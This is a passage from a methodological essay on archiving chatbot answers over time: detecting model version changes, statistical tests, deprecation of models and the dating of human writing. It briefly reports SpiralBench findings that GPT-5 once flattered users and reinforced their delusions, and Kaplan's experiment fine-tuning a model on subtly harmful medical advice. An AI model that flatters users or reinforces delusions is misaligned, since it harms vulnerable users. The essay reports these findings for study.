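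Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions on that subject and had a model produce six paraphrases of each. Another model classified the answers, and the score was the percentage of answers that showed the intended behavior. Before looking for changes, he ran a *null test*, comparing two sets of answers from one unchanged model. Across 40 comparisons, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, as one would expect by chance.

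The smallest detectable change depends on the *standard error*, which measures how far a result typically differs from the true value by chance. Kaplan sets the threshold at 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large requires four times as many questions. Paraphrases do not count as extra questions because the answers to them are correlated.

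The threshold also depends on how predictable the model is. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering behaved as intended about 95 percent of the time, and 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 points. A Llama model behaved as intended about 63 percent of the time, and with the same questions the smallest detectable change was about 8 to 11 points. When a comparison found no change, Kaplan also reports the largest change that the data do not rule out.

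For an archive that compares a framing's share in two weeks, the same rule gives the number of independent answers needed each week:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent takes about 59 answers a week, and a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes 196. With 20 answers a week, a framing that starts at 10 percent would have to reach roughly 46 percent to be detected reliably. The formula is an approximation that works poorly for shares near zero, where Fisher's test is safer.

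Kaplan's null test would also be useful to an archive. If the archivist randomly splits each day's answers in half and compares the halves, any differences show how much apparent change the method produces when nothing has changed.

### A weekly query budget

Repeating prompts quickly becomes the largest part of an archive's work. AI Watchman already collects 12,484 model answers per round. If Dai and colleagues repeated each prompt 20 times, they would collect about 250,000 answers per round, and each round would take 200 days instead of ten at the present speed.

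An archive of framings needs fewer questions and more answers to each. The illustrative plan below covers four assistants and uses three neutral wordings per issue, with questions asked daily for new issues and weekly for older ones. The control questions help reveal changes in the assistants.

| Part of the plan | Calculation | Answers per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 new issues | 10 × 4 assistants × 3 wordings × 5 answers × 7 days | 4,200 |
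| 30 older issues | 30 × 4 assistants × 3 wordings × 7 answers | 2,520 |
| 10 control questions | 10 × 4 assistants × 20 answers | 800 |
| Total | | 7,520 |

Collecting the answers through programming interfaces would cost between about $130 and $1,320 a week, excluding staff, at the 1.7 to 17.5 cents per answer that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue paid in its election test. In the consumer apps, time is a tighter limit than money. Each assistant would receive 1,880 questions a week, which would take about 38 hours at Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 questions every three hours.

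For each new issue, the plan yields 105 answers per assistant per week. If the answers were independent, that would give a 96 percent chance of catching a framing used 3 percent of the time, and a 65 percent chance of catching one used 1 percent of the time. Raising the 65 percent chance to 95 percent would take 299 answers per issue and assistant, which would roughly double the plan's total to 15,280 answers a week.

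## Telling a changed model from a changed world

Suppose the phrase "unpaid posthumous labour" appears in none of the assistant's 20 answers on March 5 and in 12 of 20 on March 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 22,000 tries (Fisher's exact test), so something probably changed during the week. The stored answers could look the same whether the change was in the world or in the model. If a blogger coined the phrase on March 8 and the assistant's search tool found the post, a person had it first. If the company replaced the model on March 8, the new model may have produced the phrase without any human source.

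### What can change between two dates

| What changes | What it could look like in the insurer case |
|---|---|
| Model | The company installs a model with a later training cutoff |
| Standing instructions | A new instruction tells the assistant to consider everyone an issue affects |
| Filters | A filter stops blocking answers about people who have recently died |
| Routing | The service starts sending such questions to a model that reasons for longer |
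| Search results | The search tool finds a new essay about the dead woman's work |
| Events | Her sister sues the insurer for wages |

The first four rows are forms of *version churn*, the frequent replacement or adjustment of the system behind an assistant, whether or not the company announces it. Archivists can also cause a change by editing a prompt or updating the capture script.

An assistant without a search tool has no access to current news, so if its answers to an unchanged prompt shift, the cause must be chance or a change in the system.

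*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made it widely known that chatbots' behavior can change between versions. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. On the prime-number task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to work step by step and called nearly every number composite. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It also answered fewer opinion questions than the March version.

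OpenAI offered the two versions under separate names, so Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing different models. An archive of answers from a consumer app usually records only the product's name.

### Questions that should not follow the news

Cen and colleagues designed the survey in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* to help separate changes in a model from changes in the world. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, one as written and 21 with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They also included 32 questions unrelated to the election. They sent most of the prompts to 12 models daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024, and the rest weekly to save money.

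| Type of question | Number | Example | What could change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 158 | When the election takes place | The system |
| Exogenous | 415 | Which candidate voters trust most on the economy | The system or events |
| Baseline | 32 | Mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions from existing tests | The system as a whole |

The endogenous and baseline questions serve as controls. If the endogenous and exogenous answers shift on the same day, the system has probably changed. If the baseline answers stay the same when this happens, the company may have changed only how the system handles elections. If only the exogenous answers shift, events are a plausible cause.

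Cen and colleagues compared free-text answers by turning each one into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured how far each day's embedding was from the average for that model and question over the whole period. They found both gradual drifts and abrupt, lasting shifts, which they call step changes.

The clearest steps came on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October step affected only GPT-4o and occurred because OpenAI had switched the name "gpt-4o" from the May version of the model to the August version. The September 3 step appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini, and was clearer for predictions than for facts about the election process. Cen and colleagues could not explain either September step.

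It would be odd for two rival companies to change several models on the same day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed the September 3 step, was also a dated version that should have stayed fixed. The study's Perplexity model switched versions on September 3 too, so the researchers may have edited their own setup that day. Such an edit could have caused the step, although the paper gives no evidence of one. An archive should log changes to its own software as carefully as changes to the assistants.

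The changes were mild. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote, saying an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it apologized first and then said much the same. An embedding can shift with a change like this, which doesn't affect framing, but may barely shift when a long answer gains one new argument. Embeddings are useful for finding dates on which to read the answers, but they can't replace reading them.

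Answers also fluctuated without any lasting change, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero. When asked about recent stories that might hurt Joe Biden, Gemini 1.0 Pro mentioned an investigation into his son's business dealings on one date, and classified documents and his age on a later one. The model had no access to the web, but anyone who saw only those two answers might have thought that the news had changed.

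### The same model with and without search

Eight of the 12 models had no web access. Perplexity's model searched the web itself. Cen and colleagues gave three of the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google search tool, which let them compare those three with and without search.

The versions with search often varied more than those without it. In September, when asked whom voters trusted most on the economy, Gemini with search named Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, while Gemini without search usually referred only to "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate". This difference is consistent with the search version picking up news.

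Claude was an exception, because its online version showed none of the steps that appeared in its offline version. This was apparently because the researchers cut every answer off after 128 tokens to save money. Many online answers began by restating the question and ended before answering it, which made them look alike from day to day. In mid-October, the online version of GPT-4o showed a step that may have come from an increase in unfinished answers.

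The offline models also show why exogenous questions need a comparison without search. Around September 24, the offline version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answers to exogenous questions but not to endogenous ones. On September 23, it predicted an exit poll that "still reflects a net unfavorable rating" for Harris. The next day, its prediction referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". This small change in how the model presented her standing with voters can't have come from that week's news. If the researchers had tested Claude only with search, they might have attributed the change to the campaign.

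An archivist can combine the two comparisons by asking the control questions and the questions about the new issue on the same day, with search on and off.

| Control questions | New issue, search off | New issue, search on | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Changed | New web pages, or a change in the search tool |
| Steady | Changed | Changed | A change in the system that affects this topic |
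| Changed | Changed | Changed | A general change in the system |
| Changed | Steady | Steady | A general change that did not affect this issue |

If the number of answers using the phrase rose from none to 12 only with search on, the archivist should look for the phrase in the saved copies of the cited pages. If the number also rose with search off, a blog post published that week is an unlikely source, unless the company had just installed a model trained on that post.

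Controls only help if they resemble the questions they check. A mathematics test would probably miss a change in how an assistant discusses the dead. A better control for the insurer case would be "Who should own the letters a dead person leaves behind?" This is an old dispute with familiar arguments, and the archivist can code the answers for framings similar to those in the insurer case. If that case became famous, an assistant with search on might mention it even when asked about letters, so the archivist should first check the answers given with search off.

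Control questions should also use the same reasoning setting as the other questions. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers on safety questions hardly shifted until 90 percent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A control question asked only with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that affects answers given without it.

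### Thirty days in the chat window

Cen and colleagues did not test consumer apps, which at the time limited the number of questions too strictly and made it hard to remove the effects of past chats. Vasilyev used the apps but asked far fewer questions. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, five chatbot configurations (Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort) each judged 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day. Each of the 600 runs used a new temporary chat, and together they produced 16,500 judgments.

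The actions came from the last four administrations, and the latest dated from January 2026, more than half a year before the test. The scores were meant to cover each action's effect over 50 years. A few weeks of news should hardly affect such judgments, so the questions about past actions can work as controls.

Each day's second run immediately followed the first and used an identical prompt, so the same-day differences of 0.27 to 0.55 points, on a scale from −5 to +5, reflect the chatbots' randomness. Differences between consecutive days were 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the prompt, because the items were reordered each day but not between runs on the same day. In an archive that shuffles its questions every day, the changing order would also add to the differences between days.

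After that first jump, the answers drifted slowly. For every configuration except Mistral's, scores 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart. Switching to another company's chatbot changed the scores more than waiting 25 days with the same one. Mistral's scores drifted much further, mostly because its service changed mid-month.

Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

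| Chatbot | When | What a user could notice | How the judgments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 18–21 and 23–24 | It gave a different training cutoff when asked | Comments were 16 percent longer, and reforms seemed less contested |
| Mistral | From September 27 | The private chat option had a new name, and the "Think" option disappeared the next day | Comments on actions grew from 31 to 90 characters, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
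| Claude Opus 5, both settings | Five days between September 15 and 21 | Nothing | Scores moved towards zero, and about twice as many comments expressed doubt |

Sonnet 5 normally gave its cutoff as January 2026, but on those six days it gave August. On September 22, in the middle of the period, it gave January again, and the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were also returned to normal. Vasilyev warns that a model's statement about its own cutoff does not reliably identify the model. But the fact that all three changed together suggests that the company was running a different model or configuration under the same name. A real change of cutoff would matter to an archive because the August model could have learned from seven more months of human writing.

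Mistral began moving its users to a new version of the service in phases on September 14, and Vasilyev's account changed on September 27. Two libraries capturing answers on September 20 could therefore have received them from different systems without knowing it. Longer answers also have room for more framings, so if an assistant's answers triple in length overnight, the labour framing may appear for the first time only because the assistant has begun to give a second or third reason.

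The Opus 5 episode would have been the hardest to notice. The model gave the same cutoff every day, its comments stayed the same length, and Anthropic's published instructions for it showed no new version during the month. But the share of zero scores, meaning no material long-term effect, rose from its usual 2.5 percent or less to 8 percent at one effort setting and 14 percent at the other. Only repeatedly asking the model for a judgment could have revealed the change. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev does not know what caused it.

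### Testing whether a change is real

Vasilyev used a *permutation test* to check whether chance could explain the changes. The test for Sonnet's comments works as follows:

1. Calculate the average comment length for each day.
2. Compare the six days with an August cutoff with the 23 days with a January cutoff. The averages are 82.5 and 71 characters, a difference of 11.5. (Vasilyev left out one day on which Sonnet gave both cutoffs.)
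3. Forget which days were which, and choose any six of the 29 days as the "August" group. There are 475,020 ways to do this.
4. Calculate the difference for every possible choice.
5. Find the share of choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. That share is the p-value.

The p-value for comment length was below 0.0001, so six randomly chosen days would almost never separate the long comments from the short ones this well. The test treats each day as one observation because all the comments from one day may share the same hidden configuration.

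An archivist can use the same test for framings. Suppose the share of answers with the labour framing was higher on each of the four days after a suspected update than on any of the four days before it. There are 70 ways to choose four days from eight, and only two put the four highest shares in one group and the four lowest in the other, the observed split and its reverse. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9 percent. With three days on each side, it could not be lower than 2/20, or 10 percent, so the archivist would need more days, no matter how many answers the archive held for each day.

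The test assumes that if nothing had changed, the daily results would be equally likely in any order. Slow drift weakens this assumption because it makes neighbouring days resemble each other and any two halves of a month tend to differ. Mistral's case is still strong, because its confidence dropped in one step on September 27 and was lower on every later day than on any earlier day.

Opus 5 required a different comparison. Vasilyev had sorted Sonnet's days by the cutoff it reported, which is separate from the judgments being tested. But the five Opus days stood out only because their judgments were unusually neutral, so testing whether those judgments were unusually neutral would be circular. There are 142,506 ways to choose five days from 30, and some will look unusual even in a month without any change.

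Vasilyev therefore divided the month at the release of Opus 5.5, a date that did not depend on the scores, and compared the nine days before it with the 21 days starting that day. This made a difference harder to detect because the first group included four normal days. Even so, 11 of the 12 measures differed at the 5 percent level, and the twelfth had a p-value of 0.055. The safeguard is imperfect because Vasilyev identified the episode afterwards and could already see that it ended on the release date. An archive can do better by deciding in advance to test for a change at every announced release.

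### One name, two months, opposite behaviour

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change under an unchanged API name. In early October 2025, they tested gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 conversation openers that the SpiralBench project had used in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch. In SpiralBench's August results, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

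The same model graded the conversations from both dates, and GPT-4o's results through the API were roughly the same in August and October. A change in the method would probably have affected both models, so GPT-4o served as a control. The comparison is still based on few conversations, and with only two test dates nobody can tell when in those two months the change occurred.

OpenAI's documentation said that the name pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was currently using. A *moving alias* like this follows the product better than a fixed version does, but archivists can't tell from the name alone when the model behind it changes. To help find out, they can query both the alias and a dated version. If only the alias's answers change, the company has probably moved it to a new model. If both change, the cause may be the archivist's own script.

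### Detecting changes automatically

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect a change in a model than collecting essays. The test repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. Monitoring a model this way for a year costs about 14 cents, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The researchers checked 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two companies they asked declined to give details, and one said it changes its systems regularly.

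Many APIs do not reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead looks for prompts on which two or more tokens are almost tied for first place. A tiny change in the model can change which of them is chosen, so the answers to these prompts change noticeably even when most others do not. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. The prompts have to be found separately for each service, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary questions for all of them. Its statistical test adds up evidence as answers arrive, so researchers can check the result at any time. With an ordinary test, checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false alarms.

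These methods show an archivist when to check for a change in the assistant's framings, but not whether one has occurred. A very sensitive test could react to a change in how the server rounds numbers, even if the answers about the insurer stay the same. The tests also monitor APIs, so they can miss a change made only in the app. An archive could run a test every hour and, whenever it signals a change, collect extra answers to its control questions through both the API and the app.

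### When the model is gone

All these checks require someone to question the system while it is running. A closed model runs only on computers that its company controls, so outsiders can't question it once the company withdraws it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail.

Few models stay available for long. Anthropic has retired all three Claude models that Cen and colleagues tested in 2024. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o among the models due to shut down that day, and OpenAI plans to withdraw the August 2024 version on January 14, 2027. These are the models from before and after the October 2 step, and once both are gone, outsiders will have no ordinary way to question them. AI Watchman recorded GPT-5's refusals on abortion, and that model is due to shut down on December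 11, 2026.

A *fixed version* of a model, which has a date in its name and is not supposed to change, lets archivists run tests later. Suppose the column about unpaid posthumous labour appears on March 26 and the archivist still has access to a model whose training ended in January. With search off, the archivist can describe the case to that model hundreds of times and count how often the labour framing appears. Neither the column nor any other coverage of the case could have supplied that framing. The test would therefore show whether the model could reach it without the coverage, though it would not prove what the app told people on March 5.

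Open weights, the downloadable files of a trained model, make such tests possible indefinitely. The archivist has to keep the files, because a company that hosts an open model can change how the model runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. The archive should also keep the software and settings used to run the model.

Some users want OpenAI to release retired models in this form. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports on a campaign to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy and publish the model's weights, but not its training data or methods. The campaigners are mainly attached to GPT-4o as a conversation partner, but archivists could use the same weights.

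Companies have promised much less than that. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research, but says that the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. It hopes to make past models available again at some point. Claude Opus 3 is already an exception. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model in the app and others can request API access, but Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for every model.

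OpenAI's policy page contains no comparable promise to preserve weights. It says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team after a model's shutdown date. An outside archivist can't use weights in a company's storage until the company grants access.

Notice periods are more immediately useful. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models, three for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. The chat versions, which are closest to what ChatGPT users see, are in the three-month group. OpenAI also provides shutdown dates through its API, so a script can check for them.

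An archive can use that time to question the old model and its replacement side by side. If, on the same days and with search off, the labour framing appears in 5 percent of the old model's answers and 40 percent of the new model's, the archivist knows how large a jump to expect when the app switches models. The archivist should also ask the old model a large final batch of questions, including broad ones about disputes that have not started yet, because nobody will be able to ask it anything later. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, so researchers may be unable to repeat an old test with its original settings even while the model is still running.

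## Finding the same framing in human writing

To find out whether an assistant described the dead claims handler's chatbot as unpaid labour before people did, someone has to search human writing as well as the archive of dated answers. Search tools look for words or similar passages, so they can miss the same framing expressed in different words. The archivist therefore needs a written rule for deciding whether a passage uses the framing.

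### A rule for recognising the framing

Such a rule can follow Entman's definition, which divides a framing into a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, used these elements to study American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers read 100 articles closely, identified seven framings and described the elements of each. They could then check an article for particular claims instead of relying on a general impression.

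A rule for the insurer case could read: "Code the labour framing as present if a passage treats what a dead person's words, recordings or likeness produce as that person's work, and makes payment for that work the issue. Record separately whom the passage blames, whether it condemns the practice and what remedy it proposes." The rule requires only the problem definition because a framing need not contain all four of Entman's elements. The passages below are invented.

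| Passage | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot runs on her labour, and the firm pays her estate nothing for it." | Clear match | It describes the chatbot's output as her work and objects that nobody pays |
| "Death ended her salary but not her shifts." | Paraphrase | It makes the same point without the words "unpaid", "posthumous" or "labour" |
| "The firm is making money from messages that belong to her children." | Near miss | It objects to the taking of property, which is the inheritance framing |
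| "The chatbot will put the other claims handlers out of work." | Near miss | It concerns the work of the living |
| "The firm paid her for every message, so it owes her estate nothing." | Match, opposed | It treats the case as a question of pay but sides with the firm |

The last passage also suggests that somebody had already made the opposite claim, so an archivist who finds it should look for an earlier text.

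The breadth of the matching rule can determine who appears to have framed the issue first. If the rule covered only chatbots built by employers, an old essay about a dead professor's recorded lectures could not match, and the assistant would look more original. If it accepted lack of consent in place of lack of pay, it would include Divon and Pentzold's "spectral labor". Communication researchers distinguish framings specific to one issue from generic ones that fit any subject, such as presenting news through a single person's story. A generic framing cannot establish who was first, because many old texts contain it.

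### Four ways to find a match

An exact search for "unpaid posthumous labour" is fast and repeatable, but it would miss the sentence about salary and shifts. Adding related words finds more matches but also many irrelevant passages, because a word list ignores context. Kunjar and colleagues point out that a sentence in favour of AI in education and one against it may differ only by the word "not".

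Human coders can apply the whole rule. In the mpox study, two coders decided whether each of the seven framings appeared in each of 100 articles. After two rounds they agreed on 95.1 percent of these decisions, which means that they disagreed on 34 out of 700. Raw agreement overstates reliability when most decisions are "no", so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

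The coders' kappa was 0.84, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70 percent agreement. By a common convention, anything above 0.6 is reasonably reliable. But the two coders had also written the definitions, and new coders would probably agree less often. Human coding is also slow. Of the 2,224 relevant articles in the collection, both coders labelled 100 and one labelled another 400.

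Embeddings let software rank passages by how close they are in meaning to an example. This could find the sentence about shifts, but it could also rank the near miss about the children's messages higher, since that passage has the same subject. One sentence about labour may hardly change the embedding of a long article, so the archivist should compare paragraphs. Kunjar and colleagues did not test similarity search for detecting framings, so an archive that uses it has to measure its own error rate.

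A language model can instead read each passage and apply the rule. Results varied widely in the earlier studies that Kunjar and colleagues review. On headlines about gun violence, the best scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. In another study, GPT-3.5 classified only 43 percent of television transcripts correctly, and in a third its accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent depending on the collection. In the mpox study itself, human coders consistently did better than generative models, and smaller models trained for the task sometimes did too. Current models are probably better at this task than GPT-3.5, but their accuracy on a particular framing still needs checking against passages coded by people, because the wording of the instructions and the length of the text affect the results.

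The methods work best together. Suppose that broad phrase and similarity searches produce 10,000 passages, five of which contain the labour framing. A model that recognises 90 percent of true matches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will flag four or five true matches and about 200 false ones. Two people can read all of these in a few days. A missed match is a bigger problem, because it may be the earliest. To estimate how often the procedure misses matches, someone who has not seen the search terms can write 20 paraphrases of the framing and hide them in the collection, and the archivist can count how many the procedure finds.

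### Fixing the rule before the search

Before looking at any human writing, the archivist should settle the search terms, the list of collections and the rule for what counts as the same framing, and timestamp them like the chatbot answers. Otherwise, the rule could change to suit the result. If the search turns up a 2019 essay about a dead actor whose digital double performs without pay, someone who wants the assistant to have been first may decide that the framing was really about office workers, while someone who wants the opposite may decide that any complaint about profiting from the dead will do. Either change could sound reasonable, and readers couldn't tell that the search result had prompted it.

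Using a language model to classify texts makes this easier to do, even unintentionally. Kunjar and colleagues warn that small choices of prompt and settings change a model's output enough for researchers to get the result they prefer. They also cite the risk that human coders will find "coder frames", their own first impressions, instead of the framings in the text.

The archivist has to base the coding rule on the assistant's answers, because nobody can write it before the framing exists. The archivist can test the rule on practice passages from outside the collections. If it later proves ambiguous, the archivist can revise it, but should log the change and recode everything under the new version, including the assistant's answers. Answers whose prompts supplied the framing do not count under any version. Coders should receive human and assistant passages mixed together, without dates or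 names, so that they can't judge one group more strictly.

### Where people might have written it first

| Collection | What it might contain | Date to record | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Reports, columns and readers' letters | First publication and each later version | Local and paywalled titles |
| Social media | Slogans and complaints from people with no other outlet | Posting time and any edits | Deleted posts and private groups |
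| Parliamentary records | Speeches, and evidence from unions or families | Day of the sitting or submission | Issues that no politician has raised |
| Academic papers | Arguments developed long before a case arises | First public version, such as a preprint | Unpublished drafts and talks |
| Forums | Talk among claims handlers, programmers or bereaved relatives | Time of the post | Closed or vanished sites |
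| Older texts | Arguments about earlier technologies | Date of the edition | Works that nobody has digitised |

A collection is less useful the later its writers take up an issue. A parliamentary record has reliable dates, but by the time a legislator mentions the insurer, columnists will have discussed it for weeks. Forums and trade magazines are harder to search but more likely to contain the first complaint.

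Researchers have better tools for searching news than other kinds of writing. Kunjar and colleagues collected 3,314 articles from 131 outlets through Media Cloud, an open platform. The dataset *3DLNews* (2024) covers local news from all 50 US states between 1996 and 2024, so it could contain an old version of the labour framing but no commentary on cases after 2024. LexisNexis, a commercial database, includes legal documents as well as news.

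Kunjar and colleagues found their articles by searching for "mpox" or "monkeypox", but an emerging controversy may not have a standard name yet. For the insurer case, the archivist would have to search for the firm's name and for combinations such as "chatbot" with "dead employee" or "late colleague". These searches will miss essays on dead actors or recorded lectures, so finding those requires separate, broader queries that do not mention chatbots.

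### Dates that go wrong

The date on a web page may belong to an earlier version of the text. Suppose a newspaper publishes a column about the insurer on March 3 and adds a sentence about unpaid posthumous labour on March 27. If the page still shows March 3, the new sentence will seem to predate the assistant's answer of March 5. The digital-rights group EFF says that publishers change or remove articles, sometimes without saying so, and that the Internet Archive often becomes the only place to see the changes.

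Syndication tends to cause the opposite error. A column that first appeared on March 26 may run on 40 partner sites over the following week, each showing its own date, so anyone who finds only a partner's copy will date the column too late. Kunjar and colleagues removed near-identical copies from their collection, which makes sense for comparing coverage. For dating, the archivist should keep every copy, group the copies of each column and use the earliest date.

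A crawler, the software that collects pages for a web archive, records when it fetched a page, but the page may be years older. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites by the date the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first saved them. That date is accurate enough for monthly trends but could be weeks off for a single page. Many pages have no better date. In the crawls sampled for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 percent of pages had a publication date in their code, and these were not a random subset.

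It is safer to give each human text two dates, the earliest and the latest on which its wording could have appeared. A text shows that people had the framing before March 5 only if its latest date is before March 5, and it definitely came afterwards only if its earliest date is after March 5. An undated page that a crawler first fetched on April 10 meets neither test, so the archivist can't assume it was written after March 5.

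### What an empty search is worth

If nobody finds the labour framing in human writing from before March 5, the value of that result depends on how much the search could have found. Suppose the collections hold 60 percent of the relevant writing, and the matching procedure recognises 80 percent of the passages that contain the framing. The chance of finding any one early passage would then be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent.

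| Share of relevant writing in the collections | Chance of missing the only early passage | Chance of missing all of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 14% |
| 20% | 84% | 59% |

The right-hand column assumes that the three passages are independent. If all three appeared on the same closed forum, a search that misses one will miss them all. There may also be only one or two passages from the first days of a controversy, so an empty search is least informative for the period that matters most in establishing who framed the issue first.

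The archivist can estimate coverage by taking a list of commentary that someone else compiled, such as the references in an encyclopedia article on the case, and checking how much of it the collections hold. The estimate will be too high if such lists favour well-known outlets. If the framing does not turn up, an honest archivist would report only that it was not found in the collections searched, name them, and say roughly how much they are missing.

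### Publishers and Reddit restrict the Internet Archive

Those gaps are growing because many news publishers, fearing that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine to train models, have asked the Internet Archive not to crawl their sites. Deck and Tameez (2026) counted these restrictions in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, written for Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism. They examined robots.txt files, in which websites list the crawlers they do not want.

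| Nieman Lab's count | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites refusing at least one crawler associated with the Archive | 241 | 382 |
| Local news sites among them | Not given | 342 |

In January, about 80 percent of the sites belonged to one company, USA Today Co. By May, many of the sites belonged to four other large American newspaper groups. The number of sites rose by 141, partly because Deck and Tameez added the crawler Heritrix to their list and checked some sites outside the original database of 1,167.

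Some of these restrictions may have no effect. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that the service does not use several of the crawlers that publishers block. Deck and Tameez kept one of them in their count because publishers believe that the Archive uses it. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* gives a smaller count with the same problem. It reports that 23 major news sites and Reddit block "ia_archiverbot", another crawler that Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use. Both counts are better evidence of what publishers want than of how many pages are missing.

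According to EFF, The New York Times blocks the Internet Archive with technical measures as well as robots.txt. WIRED reports that The Guardian admits the crawler but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) lists both newspapers and Reddit among the organisations that limit or block access.

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company has taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. Graham says that the Archive limits bulk downloading and is talking to publishers about their concerns. The publishers' worry about unpaid use of their work is understandable, but the restrictions apply to the writing an archivist would need. A local reporter broke the insurer story, and the firm's employees might well have discussed it on Reddit first. Researchers may still find the article on the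 newspaper's website or in a commercial database, but without an independent copy they have to trust the publisher about what the article said on March 2.

An archive can reduce the problem by also saving human commentary. From the day an issue is added to the question list, a script can save the articles and public posts that mention it, where the law and the sites' terms allow, and timestamp them along with the assistant's answers. The script can't recover what people wrote before that day.

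### How much of the web AI now writes

Even a complete collection of recent web pages would mix human writing with AI text. Three studies published in 2026 used detection software to estimate how much online text AI has written or edited.

| Study | Pages examined | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
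| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites first archived around mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |

For the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, and ran them through a free detector called Open Pangram. Most pages in any crawl are old, so the overall share is much lower than the share among recent pages. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes. Pew also compared Open Pangram with the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96 percent of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61 because both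 classify most pages as human.

Dolezal and colleagues used a commercial Pangram detector to test websites that the Wayback Machine first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph from each site if it had at least 100 words. In their own trials, the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they used only 20 human and 20 AI texts for each range of lengths, so they could have missed an error rate of a few percent. Detection is much harder on very short texts. On passages of up to ten words, another detector, Binoculars, caught 62 percent of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 35 percent of the human ones. A phrase such as "unpaid posthumous labour" is far too short to test on its own, and so are many social media posts.

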